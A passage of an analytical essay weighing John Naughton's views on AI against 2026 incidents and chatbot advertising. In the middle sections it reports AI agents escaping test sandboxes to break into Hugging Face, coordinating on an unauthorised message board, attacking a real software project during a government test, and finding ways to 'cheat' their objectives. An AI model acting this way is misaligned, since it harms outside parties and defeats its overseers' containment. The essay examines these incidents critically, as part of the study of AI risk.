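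Adding people to a team does not add ability the way improving a machine can, and it usually makes the team slower. In 1997, for example, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to a single computer, IBM's Deep Blue. Two years later he played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet, and won after four months.

Russell's own example of a badly chosen goal involves both a corporation and a machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes recommender algorithms that social media companies set to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what people like, but also by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. This resembles what Zuboff calls economies of action, except that nobody at the company has to plan it. The evidence that YouTube's algorithm did this is weak, but the example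 separates two problems that Naughton's comparison treats as one. The company chooses the goal because it wants revenue, and the machine may then pursue that goal in ways the company neither intended nor foresaw. Regulating the company addresses the choice of goal, but may not be enough to control how the machine pursues it.

### Eliza, Bing and the "evil" chatbot

On 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours messaging the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It produced messages saying that it would like to be human, had destructive desires and was in love with him. Earlier that month, Naughton had complained about the costs of such systems in *ChatGPT isn't a great leap forward, it's an expensive deal with the devil* (2023). He thought the alarm over Roose's exchange was hysterical, and replied in March with *Misplaced fears of an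 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023).

Naughton argued that people cannot stop treating machines as human. They did it with Eliza, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Eliza picked out keywords in what a person typed and followed a script to turn them into a reply. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on Eliza, notes that many people consider the program the precursor of today's generative AI, though it was relatively simple. ChatGPT is a large language model, a system trained on text to produce and respond to language. Naughton thought humanising it was more understandable but "still daft", because such a model only predicts the most likely next word.

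The comparison with Eliza is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Bing chatbot was in love, but a poor one to Russell, whose worry does not require a machine to have feelings. Naughton's own comparison with corporations shows this. Corporations have no feelings either, and he had written fifteen months earlier that they would pursue profit regardless of the damage to society, democracy or the planet. If a corporation can do harm without a mind, so can a language model. Saying that the system predicts words also only describes how it produces its output, and does not settle how difficult a task it can carry out that way.

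Naughton wanted readers to worry about "corporate grabs and environmental damage", in the words of a summary he reproduced on his blog. He compared the rush to invest in chatbots to a gold rush, in which the people who sell picks and shovels do best. In this case, the sellers are the huge corporations that own the cloud computing on which language models run. He was wrong to add that nobody was talking about the environmental cost of all that computing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, discusses the energy and carbon costs of large models at some length, and Naughton had just borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots" from it.

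He also underestimated what the technology would do. He thought people would most likely come to see chatbots as a significant aid to human abilities, or "spreadsheets on steroids", as a colleague had put it. Language models have become such an aid, but by the summer of 2026 companies were also running them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these agents had attacked other people's computers.

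### What profit explains about the incidents of 2026

The best-known incident came out of a safety test. Mollick (2026) explains in *Agency and Agents* that a system that can write good code can also write code for attacking other systems, so AI companies set their models hacking challenges to find out how dangerous they are. They remove the public versions' restrictions and put each agent in a "sandbox", closed off from the internet and other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

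Some experts dislike the word "rogue" for this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent had done what it was asked and had found a way to cheat. The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He attributes the panic to people believing the industry's stories about how powerful its agents are.

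Both are right to reject the idea of a rebellion, but neither description is reassuring. Russell had been warning about a machine that follows a logical path to its goal through other people's property, and he never supposed that it would have to rebel to do so.

Commercial incentives explain much of the background. Companies compete to sell agents that can finish difficult work unsupervised, so they have reason to reward models for finishing it. Competition also gives them reason to spend less time on containment than they should. But the break-in earned OpenAI nothing and embarrassed it, and it happened during a test the company was running to learn about risks. Profit may explain why OpenAI built such capable agents, but it does not explain why the agents used their abilities to break in.

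A second incident shows the gap more clearly, because the test was run by a government body with nothing to sell. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model when the model attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not make attacks less frequent. Anthropic had trained the model, so commercial pressure may still have contributed. But a publicly owned laboratory that used the same training methods could expect similar problems.

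### Has Naughton changed his mind?

His column of 2 October 2026, *AI giants are trying to sell us the apocalypse. Don't buy it*, does not mention either incident. He wrote it after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives, and after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Naughton argues that such warnings help the companies, because calling a technology dangerous enough to end the world implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors. He argues that the warnings also distract people from problems that governments could deal with now, by using competition law against monopolies and making companies legally liable for the harm their products do.

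In *Media credulity and AI hype*, a column of January 2019, Naughton complained that the technology giants promised a glorious future with a few regrettable glitches. In 2021 he wrote that the industry derided fears of superintelligence as alarmist, but he now thinks it encourages them. He may be right about the companies' motives each time, but if they profit both from denying a danger and from proclaiming it, their motives don't show whether the danger exists. The sales-pitch explanation also doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning, since Coxon had resigned and Russell is a professor.

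Naughton's remedies would at least apply to the incidents. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to build better sandboxes. It is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns.

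Naughton has taken the incidents more seriously on his blog than the column might suggest. On 18 September he recommended an essay by Robin Sloan about METR's investigation. OpenAI had given the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, far too many to read, and free use of one of its models to analyse them. Naughton called this sort of problem a Catch-22. It also supports his larger point about corporate power, since independent investigators depended on the company for both the evidence and a way to analyse it.

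Five days after telling readers to leave the apocalypse to the movies, Naughton praised a Financial Times article by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Bengio argues that the hacks result from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. He thinks this method plausibly also teaches them to cheat and deceive, and that the hacks will probably become more frequent and severe as models improve. In *Wednesday 7 October, 2026*, Naughton called this "salutary sense". He likened the problem to social media algorithms that promote outrage, and said that companies that blame hacked websites for their weak defences are copying the oil industry, which blamed climate change on individuals' carbon footprints.

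A month later, in *Friday 6 November, 2026*, Naughton called a different explanation, by the writer Erik Larson, the best overview he had seen. Larson treats the Hugging Face break-in as an engineering failure and asks what objective the agents had, which tools and permissions they could use, and what limits OpenAI had set.

Naughton does not withdraw the comparison with corporations or his 2023 view in any of these posts. Both explanations fit his position, because each makes the company responsible, but they have different implications. If the fault lay in the objective and the permissions, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by designing a better test, and liability would give it a strong reason to do so. If Bengio is right, a better sandbox would have contained the agents, but they would still try to get out of the next one, and a company that didn't care about profit would have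 the same problem. Naughton has not said which explanation he believes.

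## Does surveillance capitalism explain how AI companies make money?

Naughton's case against Facebook was that a company that depends on targeted adverts for its money has to watch people. In *Big tech profited from our attention*, an Observer column of 20 February, Naughton (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots.

Naughton begins with the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Simon wanted to help organisations cope with this scarcity. Silicon Valley later built the attention economy on it, starting with Google and then Facebook. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people could ask a chatbot the questions they would have typed into Google. Naughton wonders what will replace the attention economy if people make that switch, and finds the most interesting answer in a paper about an "intention economy".

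Naughton's column doesn't mention that OpenAI had begun testing adverts in ChatGPT eleven days earlier. The tests were better evidence for his argument than anything he cited.

### Attention and intention

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of Cambridge University, published *Beware the Intention Economy* in the Harvard Data Science Review on 30 December 2024. They use "intention economy" to mean a market in signals of what people want or plan to do. Companies would gather these signals through people's conversations with AI systems.

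In the attention economy, advertisers buy a chance to be seen. They may bid for space on a web page as somebody opens it, or book a billboard for next month. In an intention economy, they could also bid to influence a plan that is still forming. In an example quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a user tells a chatbot about feeling overworked, and the chatbot later offers to book the cinema ticket they had talked about. A ticket seller would have paid for that suggestion, and the model would have worded it to suit the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn note that Zuboff described this kind of assistant in her 2019 book and called it a "market avatar".

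Most of this was a forecast. The paper calls the intention economy "more aspiration than reality", and its evidence is largely hints from technology companies. The University of Cambridge's summary mentions a 2023 request by OpenAI for data expressing human intention, a remark by a Shopify director that chatbots would get at "the user's intent", and Apple software that lets Siri suggest what a person might do next. These examples show that companies want software to work out what people are trying to do, but any useful assistant has to do that. None involves selling an intention. Naughton leaves out the paper's admission and describes the new market in the present tense.

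The idea is also less new than Naughton suggests. The Conversable Economist, an economics blog, only partly accepted that it differs from the attention economy, and pointed out that Vance Packard wrote about the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. Search advertising is an even closer precedent. Someone who types "hotel in Lisbon" into Google reveals a plan, and hotels bid to show them ads. The journalist John Battelle called Google's search records a "database of intentions" in 2003. Google, which Naughton puts at the start of the attention economy, has therefore been selling intentions for most of its existence.

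Chatbots could still change things, because people may tell them far more than they type into a search box, and if someone tells a chatbot about a plan, the chatbot can also persuade them to change it.

### What a chatbot can learn about people

To show how much companies could already infer, Naughton quotes the claim in a 2015 study's summary that computers judge people's personalities better than their friends, family, spouses and colleagues do. The study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, followed up the 2013 work on Facebook likes by two of the same researchers. The researchers had 86,220 volunteers answer 100 questions about themselves, then compared the scores with a computer's predictions from likes and with the opinions of Facebook friends.

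The computer's predictions correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. Squaring these figures shows that the computer accounted for about 31% of the differences between people and the friends for about 24%. The computer was more accurate, but both left most of the differences unexplained.

The result for spouses was less clear than the quotation implies. According to the University of Cambridge's account, the computer needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

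The comparison also somewhat favoured the computer, because the researchers had trained it to predict scores on this very questionnaire, while the friends had no such practice and gave their opinions through only ten questions. Still, the friends did about as well as people had in decades of earlier research, and the computer's judgments predicted outcomes such as drug use and political attitudes better than the friends' did. Naughton is right that likes reveal a good deal, though not quite as much as he says.

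He then claims that Facebook likes are smoke signals compared with what people reveal to ChatGPT. The best-known test of what language models can infer from ordinary writing partly supports him. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each user's age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the model correctly placed a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual turn that drivers make there.

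But people had supplied the right answers by studying the same users' profiles. The test therefore shows that a model can do a detective's work quickly and cheaply, but not that it notices things a detective would miss. The cost may matter more for surveillance, since nobody could afford to pay detectives to read a billion people's conversations.

Naughton also invites readers to ask ChatGPT for a brief profile of themselves, based on their past conversations, and to ponder the result. This is a poor test, because people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same description, telling each of them it was a personal assessment, and they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5 on average.

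### Adverts in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to show adverts in ChatGPT (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). It began testing them on 9 February with adult Americans who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The more expensive subscriptions stayed free of adverts.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to adverts. Adverts are labelled, appear apart from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps adverts away from health and politics and doesn't show them to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, which depends on working out users' ages. People can switch personalisation off. The January announcement added that OpenAI does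 not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it.

OpenAI also promises never to sell users' data to advertisers. This would rule out surveillance capitalism as Naughton defined it in 2018, but not as Zuboff defines it, because in her definition companies keep the data and sell predictions.

By October 2026, the system that chooses ChatGPT's adverts had become fairly elaborate, and it ran separately from the system that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the advert system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses these to look for adverts that might fit. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and nominates candidates. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And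 Serves Ads* (2026), the system also runs auctions and interprets what the user wants over several messages instead of relying on the latest one.

When an AI company uses a person's message first to produce an answer and then to choose an advert, it does something very close to what Google began doing in 2001. The second use makes the message what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus.

OpenAI has since added tools that its February notice did not mention. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, says that in most campaigns advertisers now either pay by the click or have the system aim for a result, such as a sale. Many use a tracking pixel, code on the advertiser's own website that reports what visitors do there, so OpenAI can learn what people did after they left ChatGPT. Advertisers can also use "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means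 lists of people they already have on file. In February OpenAI matched adverts to topics and promised guardrails against "narrow ads targeting". Less than seven months later, it was offering the kind of tools that Facebook sells.

One important part of Chaudhary and Penn's forecast therefore came true within two years, since companies now bid to respond to what people tell a chatbot. The more alarming part has not happened. In their cinema example, the sales pitch is part of the chatbot's own reply, which OpenAI's policy of separating adverts from answers forbids. OpenAI could change that policy, and it said in its August statement that it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

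It is unclear how well the adverts work. OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales were three times its spending on adverts over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30p of each £1 of sales after paying for the goods, it earns 90p for every £1 it spends on adverts, and so loses 10p. Some of those customers would probably have bought anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that several agencies had complained days earlier that they were not seeing results.

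### Who pays the AI companies?

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. The number of advertisers who had used it rose from about 20,000 in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*) to more than 100,000 by 21 October (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year. That was just after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

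OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Even a full year of adverts at the Cyber Monday rate would bring in less than 9% of that, and the actual share will be much smaller because the advertising business started from nothing in February. If the annual rate rose steadily to $1 billion by the end of August and $2 billion by Cyber Monday, then ran at $3 billion through December, adverts would bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. That would be under 3% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 98% at Meta.

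OpenAI says its other sources of income are consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and fees from developers who build its models into their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also earns money from subscribers and businesses, and promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of adverts. Surveillance capitalism therefore explains very little of how either company has made money so far. Naughton does not consider this in his column, and treats chatbot companies as though they had the same customers as Google and Facebook.

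Advertising could still become much more important to OpenAI. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $3 billion a year from adverts is only about $2.50 per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Most people will never subscribe, so adverts are the obvious way to earn money from them. The Information reports that OpenAI wants the revenue to help cover the cost of its AI, and Google was in a similar position in 2001.

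Whether a company gains from extra use depends on how it makes money. Suppose each conversation costs 2p in computing. A subscriber who pays £20 a month costs the company £6 for 300 conversations and £12 for 600, so the second 300 reduce its profit by £6. If adverts shown to a free user bring in 3p per conversation, the company makes a profit of £3 from 300 conversations and £6 from 600. Advertising therefore gives a company a direct reason to keep people talking. This is why OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent matters, and why that promise may become harder to keep as its advertising grows.

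Subscriptions weaken this incentive without removing it. People cancel services they rarely use, so a company still wants its chatbot to become a habit, and flattering users may help. Developers usually pay by the amount of text the model processes, so their heavy use is profitable. A company can also still collect data from subscribers. It can train new models on their conversations, where its terms allow, and a chatbot that remembers years of conversations is hard to leave. Zuboff would not call this behavioural surplus, because the data improve the service, but the company still knows far more about its users than they know about it. Naughton's 2019 objection to that imbalance did not depend on advertising.

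Sales to businesses raise a different problem, because the employer pays for the chatbot that its staff use and may want to see what they ask it. Such monitoring would be closer to the workplace struggles described in Zuboff's 1988 book than to surveillance capitalism.

### Does knowing people make them easier to persuade?

Naughton's most serious charge is that the intention economy allows "much deeper psychological manipulation" through personalised conversation. The largest experiment on the subject separates the effects of conversation and personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and the researchers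 compared them with a control group whom no model had tried to persuade. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

The models moved opinions by an average of about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. So Naughton is right that conversation makes a difference.

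Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave them people's initial opinions and the reasons for those opinions. They also trained some models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and used similar details to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. These methods added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the total effect, and none added more than 1 point in any of the three studies. In Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier experiment, GPT-4's tailored messages had also done no better than untailored ones.

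Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, moving opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with these instructions, only 62% of the claims made by the newer of two versions of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system designed to be as persuasive as possible would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

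The experiment is a limited test of Naughton's claim. A chatbot that has talked to someone for two years has far more information about that person than these models had about the participants, and might use it better. The participants were paid to take part, and many people would otherwise quit a political argument with a machine. Persuading someone to buy a hotel room is also different from changing their mind about immigration.

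Even so, the result is a problem for Zuboff's argument as well as Naughton's, because it suggests that a company could influence people without watching them. Strict limits on personal data would have reduced the average effect by less than half a point. Banning paid persuasion in chatbots' answers would address the danger more directly, as would making companies liable for false claims in conversational adverts. OpenAI said in January that users might soon be able to ask questions about an advert before buying, which would turn a static message into a conversation, the more persuasive format.

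Personal data are probably more useful for finding customers than for changing their minds. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a weekend in Lisbon already wants a hotel, and a hotel will pay to be the first one they see.
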